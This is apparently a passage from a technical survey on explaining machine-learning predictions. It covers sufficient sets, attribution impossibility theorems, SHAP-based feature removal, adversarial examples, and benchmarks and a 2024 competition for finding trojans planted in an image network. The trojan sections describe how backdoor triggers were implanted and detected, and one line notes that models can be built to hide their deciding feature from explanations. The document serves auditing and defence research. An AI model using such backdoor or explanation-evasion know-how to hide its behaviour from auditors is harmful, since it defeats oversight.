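A sufficient set is a set of features whose present values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and which loses that guarantee if any member is dropped. This applicant has two sufficient sets, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. A minimal change is a set of features that can alter the prediction if they all change, but not if any of them stays fixed. The minimal changes for this applicant are $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, because the applicant loses the loan by losing either the income or both the savings and the guarantor.

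Each family determines the other. A set that meets both $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ must contain 1 and at least one of 2 and 3, so the minimal sets are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. Conversely, the minimal sets that meet both $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ are $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that this holds for any classifier and any single case. This is because fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction exactly when no change to the remaining features can alter it, so the set must contain at least one feature from every minimal change.

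By this duality, if an attack alters the prediction by changing one feature alone, that feature belongs to every sufficient set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature belongs to some sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal change. A feature that belongs to neither is irrelevant to this prediction, although the model may use it for other inputs. For an applicant with savings and a guarantor but no income, $(0,1,1)$, the only sufficient set and the only minimal change are both $\{1\}$, so savings and the guarantor cannot affect this refusal.

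The 2020 theorem concerns changes that switch the prediction to any other class, so it does not cover targeted attacks, such as AGI's searches for one chosen false class. A change that fails to reach that class may still reach a different one. Ordinary image attacks also rarely return minimal changes, since an attack with a Euclidean bound changes almost every pixel. And a bounded attack tests only nearby values, whereas the definition of a sufficient set covers every value the other features could take.

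### The global version

The earlier paper, from 2019, proves a different duality, which concerns the model as a whole instead of one applicant. Its "absolute explanation" is a minimal combination of feature values that guarantees a prediction for every input with those values. Its "counterexample" is a minimal combination that guarantees some other prediction. For approval by the bank, the absolute explanations are

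- $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$
- $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$

and the counterexamples are

- $x_1 = 0$
- $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$.

Every explanation must contradict every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise some input would match both, and the model would have to give it two different predictions.

The global lists look like the local ones for the applicant $(1,1,1)$, but they mean different things. A local minimal change shows that some new values of those features alter that applicant's prediction, while a global counterexample guarantees a different prediction whatever the other features are. A universal trigger that changes 99% of predictions is therefore not a counterexample in this sense. To turn a counterexample into an adversarial example for one applicant, Ignatiev and colleagues keep the counterexample's values and take the rest from the applicant's file. The closest adversarial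 example comes from the counterexample nearest to that applicant.

Small neural networks that distinguish two handwritten digits illustrate the global duality. In one image of a 5, only 20 black-or-white pixels were allowed to vary. Each of the 20 was an explanation by itself, because keeping that one pixel at the right value preserved the label, whatever the values of the other 19. The only counterexample therefore had to contradict all 20 explanations, and setting all 20 pixels to white made the network label the image as a 6. An attribution method that removed one pixel at a time would have given none of them any importance.

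### Computing these sets

Attacks can speed up the search for a sufficient set, and a verifier can then certify it. For the applicant $(1,1,1)$, the search could run as follows:

1. Fix nothing. The verifier finds that the bank can refuse, and the search reduces the difference to the minimal change $\{1\}$.
2. Fix income, the smallest set that meets $\{1\}$. The verifier finds a refusal at $(1,0,0)$, which gives the minimal change $\{2,3\}$.
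3. Fix income and savings, which together meet both changes. The verifier proves that no refusal is possible, so $\{1,2\}$ is sufficient.

An attack can replace the verifier in the first two steps, because any change it finds is valid. It cannot complete the third, which requires an exhaustive search. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) combines attacks with a verifier in this way for text. Batches of attacks that change few features produce many small change sets with little computation, which reduces the number of calls to the verifier.

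Verification and choosing a smallest set that meets all the changes are both NP-hard, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can handle the second problem in practice, and that going through the minimal changes often takes less computation than searching directly for the smallest sufficient set. For neural networks, verification is the larger obstacle. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) still describes exact explanations of neural networks as a substantial computational challenge, with verifiers used to approximate them.

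Tree ensembles are easier. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every sufficient set and every minimal change for all cases in six tabular datasets, using ensembles with 50 shallow trees per class. The average time per case ranged from 0.1 seconds to 17 seconds, with the slowest being a dataset of German credit applicants, who had an average of 59 sufficient sets and 67 minimal changes each. An attack on one of these applicants' cases would return one reason out of dozens, and an attack with a different norm or starting point could return another.

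They also compared minimal changes with SHAP on a classifier that separates real handwritten digits from generated ones. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest changes, about 60 pixels on average, and selected the same number of pixels with the largest SHAP scores. The two sets shared 40% of their pixels. Two random sets of this size would share about 8%, so the methods are related, but most of the selected SHAP pixels were not in any of the 100 changes.

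### The impossibility theorem

For the bank's rule at $(1,1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0,0)$, the Shapley values are $2/3$ for income and $1/6$ each for savings and the guarantor. A model that simply adds the three features with those weights has the same Shapley values. Losing the savings lowers the additive model's score by a sixth but does not change the output of the bank's rule, because the guarantor is enough. The attribution is therefore no help in deciding whether the applicant can safely spend the savings.

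In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of single-feature functions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

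The user wants to know how the output behaves when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline, or part of it, lies outside the range of interest.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

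A one-feature example shows the main idea of the proof. The feature is income, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1, and the range of interest runs from 0.8 to 1.2. In model A, the score falls from 0 at income 0 to $-0.2$ at income 0.8, then rises through 0 at income 1 to 0.2 at income 1.2. Model B's score is the negative of model A's. In both models, $f(1) - f(0) = 0$, so any complete method must give income an attribution of 0. Yet a small rise in income would help the applicant in model A and hurt the applicant in model B. Changing the score at income 0, but not in the range of interest, could give income any other attribution without changing the effect of a small rise in income.

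With more features, the same construction works if the model ignores all the others, because linearity then reduces the problem to the single feature. The theorem treats the user's conclusion as a statistical test that reads only the attribution. The null hypothesis might be "the score rises with income" and the alternative "the score falls". Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that satisfy the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the lowest over all models that satisfy the alternative. For every test of this kind,

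$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity} .$$

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives one half for both, which already reaches this limit.

"No better than guessing" thus describes the worst case over a class of models, and does not mean that half of all attributions mislead their users. It also doesn't address how to divide the difference from the baseline, which is the question attributions answer by definition. If the user knows that the model is linear, the attribution does identify its behaviour. The theorem also doesn't apply to the gradient for small enough changes, because the gradient measures the slope at the input and doesn't involve a distant baseline. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is a different claim, because SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy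 both of the requirements here, and the theorem concerns what a user can infer from the result.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this kind of inference. It concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. Models A and B show why a score of zero cannot establish such a conclusion in general.

### Average cases

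Bilodeau and colleagues also look at average performance over a simple class of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at $x = 1$, a complete and linear attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time, provided that the baseline average of $x^n$ lies between one half and 1. The calculation works if the baseline also has mean zero, a condition that the printed statement omits. Without it, disagreement can be much rarer. For $n = 2$ and a single baseline at 0.84, the attribution is positive when $a > 0.543$ and the slope is positive when $a > 0.5$, so the signs disagree only about 1.5% of the time. This doesn't affect the main theorem, but it shows how much average reliability depends on the baseline.

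Their experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond constructed models. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, where the models may have been nearly linear, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

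### Why direct queries can do better

The theorem restricts tests that see only an attribution. A user who can run the model can also look directly at the range of interest. Suppose the question is whether moving a feature by up to $\delta$ changes the output at all or changes it by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere. Suppose too that the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, a property called being $L$-Lipschitz. If the output moves by $\varepsilon$ at some point, it can't return to its original value immediately, so it must differ from that value over a stretch of up to $2\varepsilon/L$. A random query has about a $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ chance of landing there. Bilodeau and colleagues accordingly obtain a test with perfect specificity and, after $n$ queries, a sensitivity of

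$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n} .$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten features that vary together, the chance per query falls to $0.4^{10}$, or about one in ten thousand. This explains the paper's figure of roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%.

The Lipschitz limit alone does not make attributions reliable, because the impossibility theorem still holds for models that obey it. The improvement comes from querying the model at the inputs the question is about. The limit also makes a failed search informative. With one feature and the numbers above, three queries at distances of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 would rule out any movement of more than 0.01, since every point in the range lies within 0.01 of a query. In practice, however, users seldom know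 a useful value of $L$ for a deep network.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, but this criticism overlooks their result on queries. The paper proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with only one group of correlated features, and a positive result for attributions that score groups of features. Grouping suits cases such as the bank's rule, where savings and a guarantor can replace each other, so only the loss of both matters. The user still has to find the right groups, and the minimal changes are natural candidates.

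### Discarding features with small average scores

Analysts often average absolute SHAP values over a dataset and treat features with a small average as unimportant. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, ask when a small average justifies removing a feature. They count removal as safe if any two inputs that differ only in that feature receive the same output. They show that a feature can have a SHAP value of exactly zero for every case in the data and still be unsafe to remove.

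The cause is the way SHAP represents missing features. The usual version, interventional SHAP, keeps the features in a subset $S$ at their actual values and draws the rest from the data without regard to those values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] .$$

This creates combinations that never occur in the data, and the model's outputs on them can cancel out, in the SHAP value, its dependence on a feature within the data. In the main counterexample, the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. The output varies with both features around the ring, but Feature 1's SHAP value is zero everywhere on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the function with a linear program, which is possible because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs.

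A loan model with two fields can show the same effect. Suppose a quarter of applicants are employed, a quarter are self-employed and half are retired, and that all the retired applicants draw a pension while no one else does. The model gives these scores:

| Employment | Pension | Share of applicants | Model's score | SHAP value for employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | No | 25% | 1 | 0 |
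| Self-employed | No | 25% | −1 | 0 |
| Retired | Yes | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Employed | Yes | 0% | −3 | −2 |
| Self-employed | Yes | 0% | 3 | 2 |
| Retired | No | 0% | 0 | 0 |

For an employed applicant without a pension, fixing employment and drawing the pension field from the data gives an average score of $(1 - 3)/2 = -1$, which is 1 below the overall average of 0. Adding employment when the pension field is already known raises the score from 0 to 1. SHAP averages these effects, $-1$ and $+1$, so employment gets an attribution of zero. The pension field gets the entire attribution, $+1$ for the employed applicant and $-1$ for the self-employed one, although neither has a pension. An analyst who removed employment could no longer tell these two applicants apart.

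### Averaging over scrambled data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues repair the procedure by averaging over different cases. They shuffle each column of the data table independently, compute SHAP values for the scrambled rows and average those. Each feature keeps its own distribution, but any of its values can now occur with any value of another feature. In the loan example, employed and self-employed applicants with a pension each make up one eighth of the scrambled table. The mean absolute SHAP value for employment rises from 0 to $2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5$, the same as for the pension field.

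If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every possible combination, not just for the real cases, removing it is safe. With two features, the proof takes a few lines. Let $r(x_1)$ be the average output with $x_1$ fixed, $c(x_2)$ the average with $x_2$ fixed and $m$ the overall average. The SHAP value of feature 1 is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[r(x_1) - m\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(x_1,x_2) - c(x_2)\bigr] .$$

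If this is zero for every pair of values, then $f(x_1,x_2) = m + c(x_2) - r(x_1)$. Averaging both sides over $x_2$ gives $r(x_1) = \text{constant} - r(x_1)$, so $r$ is constant and $f$ depends only on $x_2$. Because the argument averages over $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed, it needs every combination of values, and real data may lack some of them. For more than two features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues need considerably more complicated algebra.

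They also prove a version for small values. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and the mean absolute SHAP value of a feature over scrambled data is at most $\epsilon$. Then some function $g$ that ignores the feature approximates the model with

$$\mathbb{E}^{*}\bigl[(f - g)^2\bigr] < d^2 \epsilon ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}^{*}$ is the average over scrambled cases. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, whether or not KernelSHAP comes close to the true SHAP values.

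The bound is loose when there are many features. Always predicting one half gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so with 20 features the guarantee adds nothing unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0006. The error is also an average over scrambled cases, among which real ones may be rare. If 20 yes-or-no features always agree in the data and each is "yes" half the time, only about two scrambled rows in a million look like a real case, and $g$ could be badly wrong on those. A large score over scrambled data may also come entirely from combinations of features that never occur, so the procedure sometimes keeps a feature that doesn't matter, though it protects against removing one that does.

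In the scientific papers that Bhattacharjee and colleagues surveyed, researchers mostly used average SHAP values to choose features for closer study and were careful about removing any. That use is less risky, although in the loan example it would still have pointed to the wrong field.

### What carries over to GAM

Global attribution mapping (GAM) takes a table of local attributions as input, so the theorems have some consequences for it, although neither is specifically about it. In the loan counterexample, GAM would give employment a weight of 0 and the pension field a weight of 1 for everyone who isn't retired, and clustering can't recover information missing from the scores. A weight of zero in every medoid therefore doesn't justify removing a feature. For retired applicants, both scores are zero, so the normalisation would divide by zero.

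The impossibility theorem is harder to apply to GAM, because it concerns a single attribution and GAM uses thousands. Signed attributions for many nearby incomes could together reveal whether the score rises with income, but GAM's normalisation removes the signs. Multiplying a model's score by $-1$ reverses the sign of every SHAP or integrated-gradients value and leaves every absolute value the same. GAM therefore gives the original and negated models the same clusters, medoids and weights, so no amount of data would let a reader of its output tell which direction of change helps the applicant.

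GAM also can't show how a model behaves between observed values. SHAP runs the model only on combinations of values found in the data, so two models that agree on all those combinations produce the same table, even if they differ at incomes that no applicant in the data has.

The repair carries over only in part. For outputs between 0 and 1, the absolute SHAP values of a case add up to at most $d$, so a mean weight of $\epsilon$ over scrambled data implies a mean absolute score of at most $d\epsilon$, and the guarantee applies with $d^3\epsilon$ in place of $d^2\epsilon$. But GAM reports the weights of medoids, and because its distance is not a metric, a medoid's small weight does not limit the weights of other cases in its cluster. The guarantee also doesn't cover LIME, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, the methods that Ibrahim and colleagues used. Running GAM itself on scrambled data would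 defeat its purpose, since some subpopulations would consist of nonexistent people. An analyst can instead use the scrambled table to decide which features to remove and the original one to form the clusters.

### When the explanation changes and the prediction does not

All these results take the attribution of a given input as fixed. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, show that the attribution can change drastically between inputs that look the same and receive almost the same output. In one demonstration, barely visible changes to an image made its explanation map display the words "this explanation was manipulated". They relate this effect to the geometry of the network and derive an upper bound on how much an explanation can change.

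With two features, for example, the inputs that share one output value form a curve, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. Moving along the curve leaves the output unchanged but turns the gradient wherever the curve bends. On a circle of radius $r$, a move of length $s$ turns the gradient by an angle of $s/r$. Shifting all the importance from one feature to the other takes a quarter turn, or a move of about $1.57r$, so the two inputs are far apart when $r$ is 10 and almost the same when $r$ is 0.01.

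ReLU networks have sharp corners, which act like circles of radius zero. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which equals $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, outputs 1.001 at both $(1.001, 1)$ and $(1, 1.001)$. The gradient assigns all the importance to $x_1$ at the first input and all of it to $x_2$ at the second. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline switch in the same way. Shapley values barely change, from $(0.501, 0.5)$ to $(0.5, 0.501)$, so the instability depends on the attribution method as well as the model.

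One reply is to smooth the corners before computing the explanation. Softplus replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr) ,$$

which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 10$, the gradient of the smoothed maximum is about $(0.5025, 0.4975)$ at one of the two inputs and the reverse at the other, so the explanation is nearly the same for both. But the smoothed function's output is about 0.07 higher than the original near the corner, and its gradient describes a slightly different model. At $(1.001, 1)$, a sufficiently small change to $x_2$ has no effect on the original output, although the smoothed explanation gives $x_2$ almost half the importance. Lowering $\beta$ makes the explanation more stable and moves the smoothed function further from the model that the bank uses.

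## Experiments where the right answer is known

The theorems on attribution describe what can go wrong in the worst case. To test a method on a particular model, researchers build a known dependence into the data or the model and check whether the method finds it. With an ordinary model, nobody knows the right explanation, so people can only judge whether an explanation looks plausible.

A model may not use a cause planted in its training data, or may use other features as well. Suppose a bank's engineers generate artificial applications in which only income decides the outcome, but postcode is correlated with income. A model trained on them may rely on postcode, and an explanation that names postcode would be marked wrong even though it describes the model correctly. Experimenters therefore need to test whether the model uses the planted cause, for instance by inserting it into new inputs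 and counting how often the output changes.

### GAM on two artificial groups

Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data with two features, A and B, and two groups of cases. In the first group, A decides the class and B is random. In the second, B decides and A is random. They drew the values evenly from these ranges:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, class 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
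| Group 1, class 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Group 2, class 1 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 4 |
| Group 2, class 2 | 3 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

A network with one hidden layer of four units learned the task from 10,000 cases and reached 99% accuracy on new ones. Ibrahim and colleagues then computed LIME attributions for 2,000 test cases and used GAM to sort the attributions into two clusters. They did this once with groups of equal size and once with three-quarters of the cases in the first group.

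| Design | Weight of A | Weight of B | Cases in cluster | Cases by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 0.93 | 0.07 | 953 | 1,000 |
| Half and half | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1,047 | 1,000 |
| 75 to 25 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1,436 | 1,500 |
| 75 to 25 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 564 | 500 |

The cluster sizes come close to those set by the design. GAM also shows that each case depends mainly on one feature, which an average would have hidden. However, Ibrahim and colleagues report only the cluster sizes, not how many cases were assigned to the right cluster, and the sizes can match even when cases from the two groups have been swapped.

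The test also evaluates LIME more than it evaluates the clustering. With only two features, GAM separates the cases in which LIME scored A higher from those in which it scored B higher, and the reported weights come from an arbitrary member of each cluster. It is still unknown whether GAM finds the right groups among twenty features, or when one reason applies to only 1% of the cases.

The appendix repeats the balanced test with other local methods, and the results are much worse. With integrated gradients, GAM put 610 cases in a cluster that gave A 89% of the importance and 1,390 in a cluster that gave B 99%. The first cluster was missing nearly 400 cases that should have depended on A. Ibrahim and colleagues found that changing the baseline greatly changed the cluster sizes and, with DeepLIFT, the feature weights too. LIME's attributions changed only slightly with the width of its sampling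 kernel.

These data have no natural baseline, so Ibrahim and colleagues searched for an input at which the network's output was neutral, to within 0.005. Many inputs can meet that requirement. A network that had learned the rule perfectly would give a neutral output wherever A equals 1 in the first group and wherever B equals 4 in the second. If the baseline is in one group and the case being explained is in the other, the straight line between them crosses a gap with no training data, where the network has to switch from one rule to the other.

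The feature that triggers the switch then gets credit for it. A network could separate the groups using B alone, which is below 2 in the first group and above 3 in the second. B then matters even for the first group, because it determines whether the network uses A. So the "known" answer holds only for changes that keep a case within its group, and a method that measures from a distant baseline can give a different answer and still be correct about the network.

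A user who didn't already know the answer could not have told from these results whether A determined the outcome in 50% or 30% of cases. Ibrahim and colleagues nevertheless present the results as showing that GAM works with any local method.

### An attack as the answer key

An attack can supply a known answer for ordinary photographs. If it may change only one region of a picture and the label switches, something in that region caused the switch. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, used this to test three attribution methods on the Inception-v3 network:

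1. They cropped 112 photographs that they had taken themselves, which rules out any overlap with the network's training set.
2. A program divided each picture into regions by colour.
3. They attacked up to ten of the largest regions, one at a time, always with "wolf spider" as the target label.
4. They discarded failed attacks, which left 608 altered pictures.
5. They ran each attribution method on the altered pictures and compared the pixels it picked out with the attacked region.

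Different copies of the same photograph were attacked in different regions, so a method could not score well by always highlighting the main object.

The methods were LIME, the plain gradient (which Göpfert and colleagues call classic salience) and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers. LIME ranks segments of the image. For each picture, Göpfert and colleagues took LIME's top segment, its top two, and so on up to 20, and let each of the gradient methods choose the same number of pixels. They measured the overlap between the chosen pixels $P$ and the attacked region $C$ with the Jaccard index,

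$$J(P, C) = \frac{|P \cap C|}{|P \cup C|} .$$

If the region has 1,000 pixels and the explanation has 1,500, of which 750 lie inside the region, the index is 750 divided by 1,750, or 0.43. Methods were ranked from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), and over 12,160 comparisons LIME had a mean rank of 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and the plain gradient 2.58. A second measure, based on how many pixels of the whole image the explanation classifies correctly, gave almost the same ranks.

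Mean ranks compare the methods with each other but don't measure how well each one did. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that all three found a substantial part of the attacked regions and clearly beat a random choice of pixels. They suggest that LIME and guided backpropagation did better because both methods focus on semantics instead of "mere gradients".

LIME's lead may have a simpler explanation. The attacked regions and LIME's segments are both connected areas of the picture, while a gradient method picks out scattered pixels. Göpfert and colleagues point out that LIME used a different segmentation algorithm, which made a perfect score almost impossible. But a connected area with a slightly different outline will still usually overlap with the region better than scattered pixels will. Averaging the gradients over LIME's segments before ranking them would have been a useful control.

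The known answer is also incomplete. Changes in the attacked region caused the label to switch from "flower" to "wolf spider", but the network computes its wolf-spider score from the whole picture. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that pixels outside the region can contribute to both labels, so a method that marks some of them isn't necessarily wrong.

### Planted trojans

A trojan is a fault that someone plants in a network so that a particular trigger produces a particular wrong output. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, by Casper, Li and colleagues, describes a benchmark built on 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 network. They planted them by training an existing ImageNet network for two more passes through the data with a small share of the images altered or relabelled:

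- Four patch trojans respond to a small picture pasted into the photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- Four style trojans respond to a texture or style spread over the whole image, such as jaguar fur or wood grain.
- Four natural-feature trojans respond to an ordinary object. The experimenters relabelled photographs that happened to contain a fork as "cicada", for example, without changing a pixel.

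The experimenters checked that the network had learned the triggers. On new images, the patches produced the planted label 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100% and the natural objects 31% to 43%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

The experimenters gave sixteen attribution methods from a standard software library an easy version of the task, using photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how well each attribution map correlated with the patch's location, and compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. Over 100 photographs and two networks, only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. The plain gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and a sampling version of Shapley values beat it on average, but not by much. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP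 were not among the methods that beat it.

This is strong evidence against trusting an attribution map just because it highlights a sensible shape. However, the score is flawed because it is higher when a map covers the whole patch, while the network may respond only to part of it, such as the emoji's eyes. A faithful map would then mark only the eyes and score lower. Occlusion works by covering the image with a patch, so it tends to produce compact blobs like the regions marked as correct. The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. Guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient at finding attacked regions, but here only the plain gradient beat the edge detector on average.

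An auditor who already has a photograph containing the trigger can see the failure without attribution. Feature-synthesis methods need no example of the trigger, because they generate an image that pushes the network towards a chosen label. The benchmark compared nine of these methods, including feature-level attacks and SNAFUE, the automated copy/paste search.

For each trojan and method, a participant looked at ten generated images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and another 100 saw the images from all nine together, for a total of 1,000 participants. SNAFUE and the two versions of feature-level attacks did best among the individual methods, but participants chose the right trigger no more than half the time with any of them. Showing all the images together worked slightly better,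 though the difference was not statistically significant. No method helped people find the style trojans.

Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis achieves more than attribution while requiring less. That is fair as a comparison of what the methods require, but the benchmark has no common score for them, because it scores attribution maps against a mask and generated images by people's answers. People also chose the trigger from eight options, which is easier than naming it unaided. Casper and colleagues warn that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than the faults a network learns by itself.

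### The 2024 competition

A competition at the 2024 conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) used the same network. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports two challenges. The first was to beat the benchmark's best result, in which people identified the trigger 49% of the time. Entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 known trojans, and 100 people judged each method in the same way as before. A team led by Yun set a new record with an improved feature-level attack, which trains the image generator itself to produce patches. Across the benchmark and the competition, several methods had helped people find all the patch and natural-feature trojans, but the style trojans remained hard to find.

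The second challenge was to name the triggers of four secret trojans, with no list of options. All four were ordinary objects.

| Entry | Spoon (labelled "lawn mower") | Carrot ("drum") | Chair ("coho salmon") | Potted plant ("punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team, feature-level attack | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson, TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
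| Tagade and Rumbelow, prototype generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Moore's team, FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Nguyen, SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Yun's team and Nicolson found all four planted causes. SNAFUE, one of the best methods in the multiple-choice benchmark, led to only one correct answer. Some of its wrong answers involved things that look alike, such as barrels and drums, or that go together, such as boxing gloves and punching bags. The network may well confuse these things too, in which case SNAFUE missed the planted cause but found a real weakness in the model.

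Both successful entries compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which an auditor often lacks. A bank that trained its only model on faulty data, for example, would have no clean copy. TextCAVs, which is not an attack, uses a model trained on pictures and text to turn a word into a direction in the network's internal activity, then measures how sensitive a class is to that direction. Its automated form looks for words to which the trojaned network is sensitive and a clean ImageNet network is not. Yun's team also used differences between the trojaned network and a clean one.

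*TextCAVs* (2024) reports that the method took third place in the competition and presents the four correct guesses as evidence that the method could be useful for interactive debugging. The paper then applies the method to an ordinary ResNet-50, where it aims only to show that the explanations are reasonable.

All these tests assume that nobody has tried to deceive the explanation method, but a developer can build a model whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide the feature that decides its predictions.

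### Does an attack reveal anything about the data?

A successful attack proves that the model depends on something in the changed pixels. To study whether a model learned such a dependence from a real regularity in the data or acquired it by accident, researchers have controlled what a second model can learn from.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many attacks exploit real regularities that people can't see. By a feature they mean any number computed from the input, such as how furry an animal looks, which is broader than a single pixel. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it goes along with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

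$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y\, f(x)\bigr] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x + \delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

Suppose a large shape in the image has the value $y$ and a faint texture has the value $0.01y$. Both identify the class perfectly. An attack that can change each value by 0.05 leaves the shape at $0.95y$, which still has the right sign, but turns the texture into $-0.04y$, which points to the wrong class, so the texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so it doesn't favor the shape over the texture.

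To test whether such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They altered each training photograph, such as one of a dog, with a small targeted attack that made a standard network label it "cat", and stored it with that label. A person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They chose each wrong label at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog "cat".

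| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. Under the fixed rule, the visible shapes are always paired with the wrong label, so a network that had learned from them would classify every clean dog as a cat and score close to zero. The new network could only have reached 43.7% by learning from the perturbations, which must therefore contain patterns that also occur in clean photographs of the target class.

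The version with random labels is less conclusive. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that a targeted attack can also leave faint traces of robust features in the image, and that these could account for at least 23.5% accuracy out of the 88% on restricted ImageNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), replying in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that this can happen but point to the version where a fixed rule assigns the new labels. In that version, the robust features are tied to the original class, and a small attack can't make them agree with the new label.

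Another objection was that the second network merely copies the first, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the result holds across different architectures, and that copying the first network's features would make the second accurate on clean images only if those features were useful for classifying them.

### Attacks that exploit accidents

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed attacks for which the experiment fails. He trained a target network $f$ and ten more networks $f_i$ on CIFAR-10, and searched for a small change that minimises

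$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \operatorname{mean}_i\, L(f_i, x, y) ,$$

where $L$ is the loss for the given label. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong class. The second keeps the other ten on the right one, which discourages the search from using any pattern that all the networks have learned.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
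| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Clean accuracy after training on the attacked images | 23.7% | 2.5% |

These figures are for attacks under the maximum norm. The last row repeats the fixed-rule experiment. The network trained on Nakkiran's images scored below chance because it learned the visible shapes together with their wrong labels. When he tested it against the shifted labels, it was right 75.9% of the time.

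Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile regularities. The images are all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule classifies the images correctly even after an attack changes every pixel by 0.9. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

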